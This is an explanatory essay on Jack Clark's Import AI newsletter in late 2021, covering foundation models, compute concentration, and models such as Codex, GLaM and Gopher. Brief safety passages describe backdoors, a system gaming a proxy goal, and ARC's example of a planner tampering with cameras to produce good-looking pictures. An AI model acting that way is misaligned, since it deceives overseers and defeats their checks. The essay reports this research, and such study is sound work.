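# Jack Clark's Import AI newsletter, July to December 2021

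## How the newsletter worked in the second half of 2021

Import AI is a weekly email newsletter about artificial intelligence research and related policy questions. Its writer, Jack Clark, began as a reporter. On the newsletter's subscription page, he says he was the world's only distributed-systems reporter, at the technology news site The Register, and later the world's only neural-network reporter, at Bloomberg. He then moved to OpenAI, which makes the GPT language models, and became its policy director. He worked there from 2016 to 2020, according to Sizzltek's *Jack Clark (AI policy expert)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. In 2021 he co-founded Anthropic, which he describes as an AI safety and research company. He skipped a few weeks in the second half of that year, sending 23 issues, numbers 256 to 278, between 6 July and 27 December.

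Clark's stated aim is to reduce information asymmetries, in which AI developers know far more about their systems than governments or the public do. On the current subscription page, he links this aim to social stability. He thinks that if many people can follow a fast-moving technical field, they will build the institutions that keep society stable. He also used the phrase in 2021, when he complained in *Import AI 260* that heavy spending on computing by a few companies had widened these asymmetries.

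Clark worked almost entirely from preprints, company blogs and press reports. Officials who would never read a paper could learn about it from the newsletter, but it left out work that laboratories had not published. He also wanted governments to measure AI systems themselves, which he proposed during these months with the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone.

### The vocabulary

Clark wrote for readers who already knew the jargon, so newcomers need a few definitions. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Software first splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The network predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the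 parameters to make a better prediction more likely. This happens billions of times. Researchers use "compute" to mean both the calculation involved and the chips that perform it.

Pre-training is the long first training on broad data. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later training that adapts the model to a particular use. For example, issue 263 covered a group at pone.dev that fine-tuned GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter model from the open-source collective Eleuther, on My Little Pony fan fiction. Pre-training was also spreading beyond text. Issue 260 described how DeepMind, Google's sister company in London, trained agents by trial and error on a huge range of computer-generated games. The agents could then cope with games they had not seen, though only inside the same simulator.

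Researchers compare models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Clark also compared models informally with GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2020. His headlines included "An Israeli GPT-3" and "A second Chinese GPT3", and in *Import AI 270*, Clark (2021) called GPT-3 "the reference model for all of this stuff". These comparisons were quick to read, but they also encouraged readers to rank models by parameter count, which is misleading when two models use their parameters differently.

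### Issue 277, item by item

Items in Import AI followed a set format. The headline was followed by a second line between ellipses, usually a joke or a gloss. The first item of the half-year, on a contest to recognise people in face masks, carried the line "FR 1, Masks 0" (Clark, 2021, *Import AI 256*). Clark then summarised the work under labels such as "What they did". He often gave his own opinion next, in a paragraph headed "Why this matters", and ended with links to the paper and the code. Some of his opinions also appeared in the summaries, but a reader could usually tell the researchers' claims from Clark's.

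*Import AI 277*, published on 13 December 2021, led with news that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection and competition agency, was considering rules on lax data security, privacy abuses and discrimination by algorithms. The item is two sentences long and has no "Why this matters" note, but it refers back to *Import AI 275* (Clark, 2021), which reported that the commission had hired three advisers from AI Now, a research group at New York University. Such references appear throughout the newsletter and let regular readers follow a story that no single item told in full.

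Two large language models came next, Google's GLaM and DeepMind's Gopher. Clark warned that GLaM's 1.2 trillion parameters were not comparable with GPT-3's 175 billion, because GLaM uses only some of its parameters on each token.

The fourth item was about a benchmark for Catalan. Researchers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center had modelled it on GLUE, an English-language test collection, and included tasks such as labelling parts of speech, picking out names and answering questions about a passage. Clark applied to it the business saying that you can't manage what you can't measure. He had used nearly the same words a month earlier in *Import AI 274* (Clark, 2021) about SustainBench, a set of tests for tracking the United Nations' development goals from satellite and survey data. His case for governments measuring AI rests on the same idea.

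Clark also covered work in which DeepMind's researchers helped mathematicians reach two results, one in topology and one in representation theory. A mathematician starts with a hunch that one property of an object depends on another. The researchers train a network on many examples to predict the second property from the first, and the mathematician studies how well it does and refines the hunch. A single graphics processor could train the necessary models in a few hours. DeepMind acknowledged that the method needs plenty of examples and a pattern that shows up in cases small enough to calculate. Clark called this "Centaur Math", half human and half machine, and thought it showed what future discovery would look like. He was right about the direction, but the human share of the work has shrunk a good deal since. Some two hundred issues later, he opened *Import AI 480* with an AI science startup,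 Physical Superintelligence, turning a quantum conjecture into a theorem, and said such results were fast becoming unremarkable.

The sixth item, "Anthropic bits and pieces", was an announcement in which Clark reminded readers that his "dayjob" was at Anthropic and linked to the company's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. In it, the company's researchers tried simple methods, such as a carefully written prompt, for making a large language model helpful, honest and harmless.

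Every issue closed with Tech Tales, a very short piece of science fiction. The story in issue 277 is presented as a document from a Defense Department archive in 2040. Trainers put software agents in a simulated room that is filling with poison, and any agent that fails to work out how the gas spreads loses its computing budget and goes into cold storage. Two agents "kiss" to share their air, but take too long and both die. Below each story Clark listed his inspirations, which for this one were Kurt Vonnegut, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), environmental design and "moral patient hood", the question of whether a thing's suffering counts.

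Clark used the stories to explore worries that he covered only briefly in the news items. In issue 264's story, a group of friends cross London in 2032, changing their masks, clothes and even their walk to confuse the cameras. In the notes, Clark credited research on recognising people by their gait. In issue 270's story, companies tire of criticism over their models' values and let each user tune a system to their own morality, until no shared ethics remains. Clark credited the row over Delphi, a system for moral judgements from the Allen Institute for AI.

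### A guest writer, and Clark's own interests

From issue 266 to issue 271, the newsletter included a section on AI ethics by Abhishek Gupta of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which Clark edited and billed as an experiment. Gupta's subjects were more practical than most of Clark's. His first section, in issue 266, covered NarxCare, software that scores patients for their risk of drug addiction. It retold a *Wired* report about a woman who was refused care because the system had marked her as high-risk. It had done so because she had been collecting opioids for her two rescue dogs, and the prescriptions were in her name.

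Later sections covered an assassination by remote-controlled gun in Iran, the institutions that governments might need for AI, and small companies that cannot afford the ethics work large ones can. In issue 268, Gupta described a review of 169 publications on AI governance in which only 39 offered tools that anyone could use, and called the proportion shocking. The section did not appear in issue 272 or any later issue that year, and Clark gave no reason.

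After Gupta left, Clark provided all the commentary, and he had a stake in the industry. He disclosed this, but not consistently. When he reported on the robotics startup Covariant in issue 260, he said he used to work with much of its founding team ("Very nice people!"). The same issue listed Anthropic among recent AI startups without mentioning that it was his. In issue 262 he noted that a study of CLIP, OpenAI's model linking images and text, was one of the last things he had worked on there. But when he used GPT-3 as the benchmark for other organizations' models, he did not mention that he had co-written the paper that introduced it. In issue 271 he praised the chipmaker Nvidia for admitting the harms its image generator might do, unlike companies "(e.g, Google)" that bury such statements, without reminding readers that he now worked for a competitor of Google.

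None of this was secret. Regular readers will have known who he was, but someone who opened a single issue might not have. Even in issue 277, the reminder comes after three items on work by Google and DeepMind.

### Safety, surveillance and data

Clark covered about a hundred items in the nineteen issues from 260 to 278, not counting the stories. About five were on AI safety in the narrow sense of preventing harm that a system's makers did not intend, which is a small share for the co-founder of a safety company. Nine were about systems for recognising or tracking people, and about twenty announced a new dataset or benchmark (a few items are in both groups).

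In issue 269 Clark summarised *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI. The paper covers how to make systems robust to rare events and deliberate attack, how to monitor them for anomalies and hidden backdoors, and how to align them, which includes preventing a system from scoring well on a stand-in for the goal without achieving the goal. Clark thought most of the remedies amounted to building more tests. He compared the paper with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, from about five years before, and thought the big change was that capable models were now on the open internet, so the problems were no longer hypothetical.

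One of those problems, abusive output from language models trained on web text, was already causing difficulty in practice. Issue 266 covered DeepMind's attempts to prevent it. The researchers tried removing toxic text from the training data, filtering the model's output with a second model, and steering the model's internal state away from toxic continuations. All three lowered the automatic toxicity scores. But when people read the output produced under the strongest measures, they judged most of the samples still flagged as likely toxic to be harmless. The score had become a poor guide just when developers would most want to rely on it. The filters also tended to remove text about marginalised groups, a harm the score didn't measure. Clark called the general problem "a huge grand challenge" and gave DeepMind credit for publishing the unfavourable results.

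Clark was more reticent about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a person can. In *Import AI #272*, he presented the views of two Google employees one after the other. Kevin Lacker, an engineer, thought a sudden jump to general superhuman ability was unlikely. He expected trouble from narrow systems that people build to do harm for profit, and wanted the effort to go into computer security. Eric Jang, a research scientist, proposed a way to build something like a conscious machine by pre-training a very large model on diverse data, then putting it through reinforcement learning among other agents until it can represent how they see it. If Jang is right that generality comes from training bigger models on more varied data, Lacker's view that a sudden jump is unlikely looks weaker. Clark did not draw this connection, and neither item has a "Why this matters"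 section.

The last issue of the year, *Import AI 278* (Clark, 2021), covered the most abstract of these safety problems, "eliciting latent knowledge". It came from ARC, a new organisation founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose a model predicts what a set of cameras will show, and a planner picks whichever actions lead to good-looking pictures. The planner could get such pictures by tampering with the cameras. The model may in some sense "know" that this has happened, and ARC wanted a way to train it to report the tampering. Clark expected no quick solution but thought partial progress would help make systems more reliable.

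Surveillance got steadier attention. "We spend a lot of time here writing about surveillance," Clark wrote in issue 272. He returned more than once to re-identification, which means matching images of the same person from different cameras. In issue 271 he called it one of the scarier uses of AI, because it makes tracking cheap wherever cameras are already installed. In issue 273 he described a test in which Chinese researchers added rain, frost, blur and other damage to images from five standard datasets. Systems that did well on clean images did not generally do well on damaged ones, which suggests that published scores overstated how well the technology would work on the street. Clark also noted that the researchers had included a few paragraphs about consent and fairness, which he thought rare in such papers.

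Issue 273 covered an equally practical study of the data behind these systems. Researchers from Huawei, York University and the University of Victoria traced the licences of six widely used datasets back through the sources of their data. They found that a company could breach a licence by building a commercial product on any of five of the datasets, including ImageNet, but not on MS COCO. Product teams at Huawei complained about the manual work the checking procedure required.

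Clark sometimes drew on the research he summarised when he commented on the news. In July 2021 the government of Henan, a Chinese province, put out a tender for a system that would use 3,000 facial-recognition cameras to help compile files on journalists and foreign students. Reuters reported this later in the year, and Clark (2021) passed on the story in *Import AI 276*. He added that he would put "a sizeable bet" on the system using re-identification too, so that the police could follow a reporter across a city and find out whom the reporter met. Reuters had not reported this. Clark presented it as a guess, and he was reasoning from the technical papers he had been summarising that autumn.

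## The "foundation models" report and the question of who can build them

On 18 August 2021 Stanford University announced a research centre for models like GPT-3, and its researchers proposed calling them "foundation models". *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) applies the term to any model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. Its examples include BERT, a language model that Google built and used in its search engine, and OpenAI's CLIP. Developers usually train such models by self-supervision, in which software creates training tasks from raw data, so nobody has to label it. BERT, for example, was trained to predict hidden words in a sentence from the words around them.

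More than a hundred people wrote the report, and its 26 sections cover topics including healthcare, law, security and the philosophy of understanding. Clark told his readers it was worth skimming.

### Emergence and homogenisation

Bommasani and colleagues saw two trends in thirty years of AI research. One was emergence, meaning that a system's behaviour arises in training without anyone building it in. In the 1990s, programmers began letting software infer from examples how to do a task. From about 2010, with deep learning, networks also learned which features of an image or sentence were useful. Later, users could give GPT-3 a new task just by describing it in a prompt, an ability that OpenAI had not specifically trained for and nobody had expected.

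In *Import AI 263*, Clark described Google researchers' tests of a new code-writing model. They put a few examples in its prompt, and its scores rose in somewhat sudden jumps as they made the model larger. Clark thought this was useful but potentially worrying, because a new ability could appear without much warning.

The other trend was homogenisation. Developers of different applications first came to share learning algorithms, then network designs, and finally trained models. By 2021 they were building almost all the best language-processing systems on a few models such as BERT. Any improvement to one of these models helps every product built on it, but any flaw can spread the same way. When researchers asked GPT-3 to complete sentences containing the word "Muslims", it produced violent language more than 60% of the time, according to Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop,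 large language model debate resurfaces* (2021). Any product built on GPT-3 would start with that problem. Bommasani and colleagues found the combination of the two trends unsettling, because companies were putting the same few models into many products before anyone knew what the models could do or how they would fail.

Emergence also makes these models hard to study on a university budget. Researchers can learn a lot from a small model if a large one does the same things more accurately, but they can't use it to study an ability that appears only above a certain size. OpenAI let a limited group of people use GPT-3 over the internet and did not release the model itself. Google had released BERT, so outsiders could examine it for bias, but to remove the cause they might have to train a different model from scratch, which very few could afford. Bommasani and colleagues wanted governments to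 pay for shared computing, as they had for the Hubble telescope and the Large Hadron Collider.

### Clark's case for more builders

The new Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), part of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), brought together more than 175 researchers from over ten departments, according to HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021). The researchers planned to build models as well as study them. In Stanford University's *Podcast episode: Percy Liang*, recorded about a year later, Liang, the centre's director, recalled that industry had been driving all the large models and that people at HAI had asked what academia could offer.

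The centre held a workshop on 23 and 24 August, and Clark gave the first of four keynote talks. The agenda (Stanford CRFM, 2021) lists his talk as "What Has Happened, Where Are We Going, and Who Gets to Build Them", followed by a panel with him and researchers from Microsoft, Facebook and Berkeley. He had told his readers that his talk would be about the centralisation of resources and power, and asked them for comments.

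Clark set out the argument in one paragraph of issue 263. He wrote that foundation models result when an organisation has built systems that can put huge amounts of compute, data, training time and engineers' time into one model. He called this the industrialisation of AI. He argued that because only a few organisations can do it, the existence of these models is evidence of "very significant power asymmetries" in AI development. He concluded that people should pay attention to the asymmetries and try to increase the number of actors able to work on the models.

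The first two steps seem right given what was known in 2021, when companies were building nearly all of the largest models. The conclusion needs more support than Clark gave it. Someone who worries about a few powerful companies could instead want laws to restrain them, or want nobody to build such models at all. Clark came closest to giving a reason in issue 260, where he wrote that societies tend to be more robust when power is spread more evenly.

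Clark's own position was also awkward. Bommasani and colleagues named his company, Anthropic, among the startups that were much richer than any university and could still afford to train the largest models, but they expected even these startups to struggle against the big technology companies. Clark was therefore writing about who could build these models while working at one of the few companies that could, but might not be able to for long.

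### The quarrel over the name

Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, told the workshop that the models were "castles in the air". He explained why in *Response on "Foundation Models"* (Malik, 2021). He liked the basic method, and his own group had used a version of it in 2014, training a network on one large set of images before fine-tuning it to find objects in another. But he disputed the suggestion that language models could be a foundation for AI research in general. He believed that intelligence develops, as it does in babies, from perceiving and acting in a physical world, which a model trained only on text has not done.

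Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, long-standing critics of relying on neural networks alone, thought the word "foundation" implied reliability. Programmers can build a word processor because the operating system underneath it stores and retrieves files almost perfectly. *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (Marcus and Davis, 2021) describes asking GPT-3 to continue a story about a thirsty person who mixes a little grape juice into some cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. Marcus and Davis also pointed out that Bommasani and colleagues admitted they did not fully understand the quality of the foundation, and asked why anyone would then call it one.

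Liang and Rishi Bommasani replied in Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021). They had held a tournament of possible names, including "inframodel" and "pluripotent model", and chose "foundation" because a foundation is unfinished and other people have to build on it. They added that a foundation can be shaky, and that they thought the existing ones were. They had avoided "foundational" because it would imply that the models supplied the basic principles of AI. In response to Malik, they said that developers could train such models on images and video as well as text, and that some already did.

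This clarifies what Stanford meant by the name but does less about its effect on people who never read the explanation. Mark Riedl, a Georgia Tech professor whom Marcus and Davis quoted, worried about that effect. He called the name a brilliant PR stunt that made the models look inevitable.

Some of the technical criticism was soon out of date. Marcus and Davis wrote that foundation models were bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to use a database. Models now do both routinely, and the theorem in *Import AI 480* is hard to dismiss as the "parlor tricks" they described. Their complaint about reliability remained valid for longer. Stanford HAI's *Foundation Models* page lists an October 2024 *Forbes* article in which Marcus cited the institute's finding that language models' answers to medical questions varied widely and were often inaccurate.

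Malik also thought it made sense for Google or Microsoft to invest in large language models, but he wanted universities to try many other things, since researchers tend to over-invest in whatever currently works. On this view, Clark's remedy of helping universities to train large models could make the problem worse. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Stanford's Proposal Over AI's 'Foundations' Creates Controversy* (2021), Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, similarly said that other important fields were "just starved for funding". How much Clark's remedy helps therefore depends on whether the most important questions can be answered without a large model, and the emergence argument suggests that many can't.

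### The objection about power

Meredith Whittaker, faculty director of the AI Now Institute, thought the new name helped the companies that made the models. Google had dismissed Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper criticising large language models. Whittaker told Tech Brew that anyone who searched for "foundation model" would not find that history. She called the renaming "an attempt at erasure". Liang and Bommasani conceded that the term carried this risk, but argued that it made the old criticisms more serious, since so many products would now be built on the models.

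*The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) argued that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and compute concentrated in a few companies, and owed little to scientific breakthroughs. It also argued that researchers who depend on those companies for equipment will find it hard to criticise them. Stella Biderman of Eleuther compared such control over research to doctors endorsing cigarettes in the 1950s.

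Clark agreed with much of this diagnosis. He noted in issue 263 that some people disliked foundation models because of how they interact with existing power structures. But he wanted more people to build them. Bender asked on Twitter whether "Don't" was a possible answer, an option Clark did not take up.

### Are smaller models enough?

Julien Simon, "chief evangelist" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes AI models, thought most organisations had no reason to compete to build very large models. In the company's *Large Language Models*, he discussed a new 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia. The two companies had used hundreds of servers costing $199,000 each, and he estimated that repeating the work would cost close to $100 million. He thought a modest gain on benchmarks did not justify the money, the added complexity or the carbon emissions.

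Simon advised companies to take the smallest existing model accurate enough for the job and fine-tune it on their own data. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, was 40% smaller and 60% faster but kept 97% of BERT's language understanding. T0, a model from the BigScience project, beat GPT-3 on many tasks at a sixteenth of the size.

Clark disagreed in issue 272. He thought large models probably had scientific, strategic and economic uses that smaller ones were unlikely to match. But he granted that building ever-bigger models might be leading researchers into a "local minima", where every small change looks like a step backwards even though a better approach exists elsewhere. They could be putting too many resources into size and too few into refining specialised models.

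Simon's $100 million is the cost of buying the servers, which the buyer could use again, so it overstates the cost of one training run. Tech Brew cited a reported $12 million for GPT-3. Most university departments couldn't afford either sum. A company with one well-defined task could sensibly follow his advice, but only if somebody else had already trained the original model, as DistilBERT's makers needed BERT first.

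### Two attempts to widen access

In issue 264 Clark reported on Mistral, Stanford's free software for training language models (unrelated to the French company founded later). Clark wrote that power was a regular subject of the newsletter, and that universities had little of it because they did not build large models. The Stanford team also released ten GPT-2-style models, five in each of two sizes. It trained the five models of each size from different random numbers, so other researchers could check whether a finding was a fluke of one training run. Clark compared the models to petri dishes that come with a record of how the organisms grew. He mentioned ten snapshots from training, but Stanford CRFM (2021) reported more than 600 for each run.

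The larger of the two sizes had 355 million parameters, about a five-hundredth of GPT-3's total. A model that size is enough to study how a language model learns, but it would lack any ability that appears only at GPT-3's scale. The team also found training harder than it had hoped. Clark wrote in issue 269 that training a multi-billion-parameter model took good engineers, good data and patience as well as compute. Giving universities more chips would therefore provide only part of what they lack.

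The other attempt was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a plan for shared computing and data for American researchers. Congress had ordered a study of it in a 2020 law, and the government appointed a task force of twelve experts in June 2021, according to the NAIRR Task Force's *NAIRR TF Interim Report 2022* (2022). HAI had campaigned for it with 22 universities, according to Stanford HAI's *National Research Cloud* page. In issue 260, Clark urged readers to answer the government's request for ideas. He also contributed to the planning, and Stanford HAI's *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021) lists him among its outside participants.

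The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021) answered the same request by asking the task force to reconsider the whole project. They saw no way to provide computing on this scale in the short or medium term without the large technology companies. They argued that public money meant to reduce those companies' control over research would therefore go to them, and researchers would learn to work with their tools. They quoted John Etchemendy, HAI's co-director, who had said that building a government supercomputer centre would be a mistake because it would be obsolete within a few years. They wanted the money to go to scholarships and to research on AI's effects, including work by lawyers, historians and community groups that does not need large-scale computing. Whittaker told FedScoop that the plan would be "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" unless the government changed it fundamentally.

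Issue 261 of Clark's newsletter contained some evidence for this. It covered a six-billion-parameter code model that a small group had fine-tuned, and one of the developers said they had used Google's chips through a company programme. Clark wondered why Google wanted to help so many outsiders make models, and asked the company to explain.

He also raised a doubt about his own remedy in another item in issue 260, on Aleph Alpha, a European startup that had raised €23 million to build a "sovereign" alternative to OpenAI. Clark saw the company as part of a shift to a world with many AI developers, and called it an open question whether this would make it harder or easier for them to coordinate. Coordination matters because some precautions work only if everyone takes them. Three companies that can build a dangerous system may be able to agree to hold it back, but thirty probably couldn't. Clark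 did not try to reconcile the question of coordination with his appeal, in the same issue, for more evenly spread power.

### How the argument has held up

A determined hobbyist can now train a small language model. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 31*, described publishing models trained from scratch, one of them on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Gwern's *‘GPT-2’ directory* lists a 2025 project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy under the title "The Best ChatGPT That $100 Can Buy". Mistral's original goal looks modest today. For the largest models, however, the gap between universities and companies has widened, and Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta spend far more on data centres than any university could afford.

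Bommasani and colleagues were too pessimistic about startups. OpenAI and Anthropic kept up, but OpenAI had investment from Microsoft, and Anthropic had investment from Amazon and Google. That is closer to Whittaker's account than to the wider distribution of power Clark had hoped for. In January 2024, the National Science Foundation began a pilot of the research resource, which combined time on public supercomputers with contributions from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. AI Now and Data & Society had correctly predicted that the companies would be involved, though they had wrongly ruled out a public share of the computing.

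Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did more to spread access than either remedy in the newsletter. In notes on a later question-and-answer session with Clark, Schaeffer recorded that people wanted the weights of Meta's LLaMA because they could use them to do research and build products. But the company that makes an open-weight model still decides how to train it, and can stop releasing new ones. In *Is the future of AI open or closed?*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues warned that closed models could lead to an unprecedented concentration of power, while open ones might be easier to misuse. Open models make Clark's coordination problem harder, since a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

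Homogenisation has become easier to document. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), a map of which models and products depend on which, showed Meta, Microsoft, Stanford and the Russian company Yandex all training models on the same collection of text, the Pile. In May 2026 Stanford HAI published an article by Bommasani, Liang and three colleagues on the first large-scale study of hiring algorithms in real use. The article warned of "systemic rejection", in which an applicant may be turned away everywhere because many employers rely on the same software and it marks the applicant down.

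The term "foundation model" has survived, though mostly among researchers. The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models". Bommasani and colleagues had considered a similar term but rejected it because it did not convey that the models were unfinished. Stanford's centre kept its own term for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although some of the questions and companies changed in between.

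## How Clark read the new large models, from Codex to Gopher

Between August and December 2021, Clark reported on these six language models, among others:

| Model | Maker | Country | Parameters | Type | Issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | Israel | 178 billion | dense | 262 |
| PLATO-XL | Baidu | China | 11 billion | dense | 269 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | China | 245 billion | dense | 270 |
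| Megatron-Turing | Microsoft and Nvidia | United States | 530 billion | dense | 270 |
| GLaM | Google | United States | 1.2 trillion | mixture of experts | 277 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | United Kingdom | 280 billion | dense | 277 |

A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small gating network selects which of them process each token. GLaM has 32 such layers with 64 experts each, and in each layer the gating network selects two for each token. As Clark reported, GLaM therefore uses only 97 billion of its parameters, about 8%, on any one token.

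GLaM has almost seven times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it uses only 97 billion of them per token, a little over half of GPT-3's total. Because different tokens go to different experts, GLaM can store more than a dense model with 97 billion parameters could. But a model's total parameter count is a poor guide to how much compute it takes. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, reports that Google's Switch Transformer, an earlier mixture of experts, had 1.7 trillion parameters and took less compute than Gopher.

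### Codex and the sudden abilities

OpenAI's Codex had at most 12 billion parameters, but it could do something that GPT-3 could not. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) collected Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories, filtered them down to 159 gigabytes and fine-tuned GPT models on them. To their surprise, starting from a model already trained on English text made the training faster but did not improve the final result.

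Researchers had usually scored such models by how closely their code resembled a reference solution. This works badly because two programs can look alike and behave differently. Chen and colleagues ran the code instead. They wrote 164 small programming problems by hand, a collection they called HumanEval, because GitHub already held solutions to most published problems. Each problem had about eight unit tests, which check that a program returns the right output for a given input. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, and GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts at each problem, Codex produced at least one working program for 70.2%.

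It is easy to read too much into the second figure. If the model writes 200 programs for a problem and 2 are correct, its estimated chance of solving the problem in one attempt is 1%, but a random 100 of those programs will include a correct one about 75% of the time. Somebody then has to find it, and a programmer who wants a suggestion usually has no tests ready. For a version of Codex with extra fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues tried picking the program that the model rated most probable. This solved 44.5% of the problems, compared with 77.5% when they used the tests to pick.

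In issue 263, from August, Clark presented Codex and GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, which was built on a version of Codex, as forerunners of a 137-billion-parameter code model from Google. He expected that people would eventually tell computers what they wanted in ordinary language. In issue 261, he had covered a small hobbyist code model, fine-tuned on just 4 gigabytes of Python.

Clark saw new abilities arriving in Google's model in "a kind of janky, sudden manner". But he noticed that the jumps appeared when the researchers only put examples in the prompt, and that the models improved more smoothly when the researchers fine-tuned them on programming problems. The Codex results fit this, since Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned all their models and the share of problems solved rose smoothly with model size.

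Two years later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps come from the choice of metric. If a 20-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time will get the whole answer right about 1% of the time. At 90% per token the figure is 12%, and at 99% it is 82%. Per-token accuracy has improved steadily, but a graph of whole-answer accuracy stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored models with measures that give partial credit, many of the jumps disappeared.

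Clark's worry still stands, because a program with one wrong token often fails, so the all-or-nothing score matters most to anyone using or misusing the model. Under this argument, developers might get some warning if they track a smoother measure and know how it relates to the ability they care about, but they often don't know that. The references in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) include the mirage paper and a later one on why predicting such abilities from scale "remained elusive".

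### Chinese models and the "peers" claim

At the start of July 2021, the model with the largest published parameter count was Wu Dao 2.0. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) had launched it on 1 June with 1.75 trillion parameters, calling it "the world's largest ever" (Du, 2021, *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*). Jie Tang, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, led the work. The model handled both text and images, and Analytics India Magazine put its training data at 4.9 terabytes, including 1.2 of Chinese and English text.

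VentureBeat described Wu Dao 2.0 as ten times larger than GPT-3. Wu Dao was a mixture of experts, like GLaM, and Clark later warned against this comparison when it was made with GLaM. BAAI built Wu Dao with FastMoE, its own open-source software for training such models, according to Tech Newsday's *China Launches A More Advanced GPT-3 Model* (2021). BAAI launched the model without a paper on how it trained the full system, and the benchmark results in the press came from BAAI. Outsiders could not tell how many parameters the model used per token, or how well it worked.

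VentureBeat also called Wu Dao an example of what Clark had named "model diffusion", the spread of GPT-3-style models to many companies and states. Clark himself gave it little attention. Two weeks after the launch, Clark (2021) covered Eleuther's GPT-J-6B in *Import AI 253* but did not mention Wu Dao. In October he counted Huawei's PanGu, with about 200 billion parameters, as the first Chinese GPT-3 and Inspur's Yuan 1.0 as the second. Leaving out Wu Dao was reasonable, since PanGu and Yuan 1.0 were dense models like GPT-3 and could be compared with it.

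Inspur used 2,128 graphics processors to train Yuan 1.0 on 5 terabytes of mostly Chinese text, after using a smaller language model to filter out poor material. Clark was most impressed by a test in which people tried to tell the model's writing from human writing. They were right 49.57% of the time, no better than guessing, and he called this "a big deal". But more than a year earlier, readers in OpenAI's similar test had managed only 52% against GPT-3, so the test could hardly show that one model was better than another. It also measured whether short passages sounded human, which is weak evidence of whether they were true.

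Clark concluded from PanGu and Yuan that Chinese companies were "peers with leading Western AI labs", and he hoped American policymakers would notice. Two large models are weak evidence for this. They show that Huawei and Inspur had the chips and engineers to repeat what OpenAI had done about a year earlier. Clark had better evidence in issue 262, where he reported that researchers at WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, had built the best systems for three language pairs in an international translation contest. That contest compared the Chinese team directly with others on the same test.

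The claim has held up well as a judgement about research ability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that scored close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the month before. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, though they are still some months behind the strongest American models.

Chinese companies lag behind in computing power. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei, its main maker of AI chips, produces far fewer than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

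Clark could not have known in October 2021 that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China a year later, but he knew most of the relevant background. In issue 266 he wrote about what he called "chiplomacy", including American pressure on the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its most advanced chip-making machines to China. He did not mention this in the item on Yuan, where it would have suggested that a country can be a peer in research and still depend on its rival for hardware.

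### What DeepMind learned from Gopher

DeepMind built Gopher partly to find out how size affects a language model. Rae and colleagues trained six models, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens from the same collection, MassiveText, and tested them on 152 tasks. Because the data stayed the same, differences between the models came from their size and the extra compute that goes with it. MassiveText held 10.5 terabytes of web pages, books, news and code. Books made up 27% of the text the models were trained on, compared with 16% for GPT-3.

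Gopher improved on the best of the smaller models by more than a quarter on 79 of the tasks and showed no gain on 16. Size helped most on tasks that depended on knowledge, such as those in medicine, science and the humanities. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60%, against 43.9% for GPT-3 and an estimated 89.8% for human experts. Forecasters competing for prizes had expected models to reach Gopher's score between June 2022 and June 2023.

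On RACE-h, a reading test from high-school exams, the models with 1.4 and 7.1 billion parameters scored 26% and 31%, hardly better than guessing, while Gopher, with 280 billion, scored 72%. DeepMind trained no models between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, so although the rise looks like one of Clark's sudden jumps, the ability may have built up gradually.

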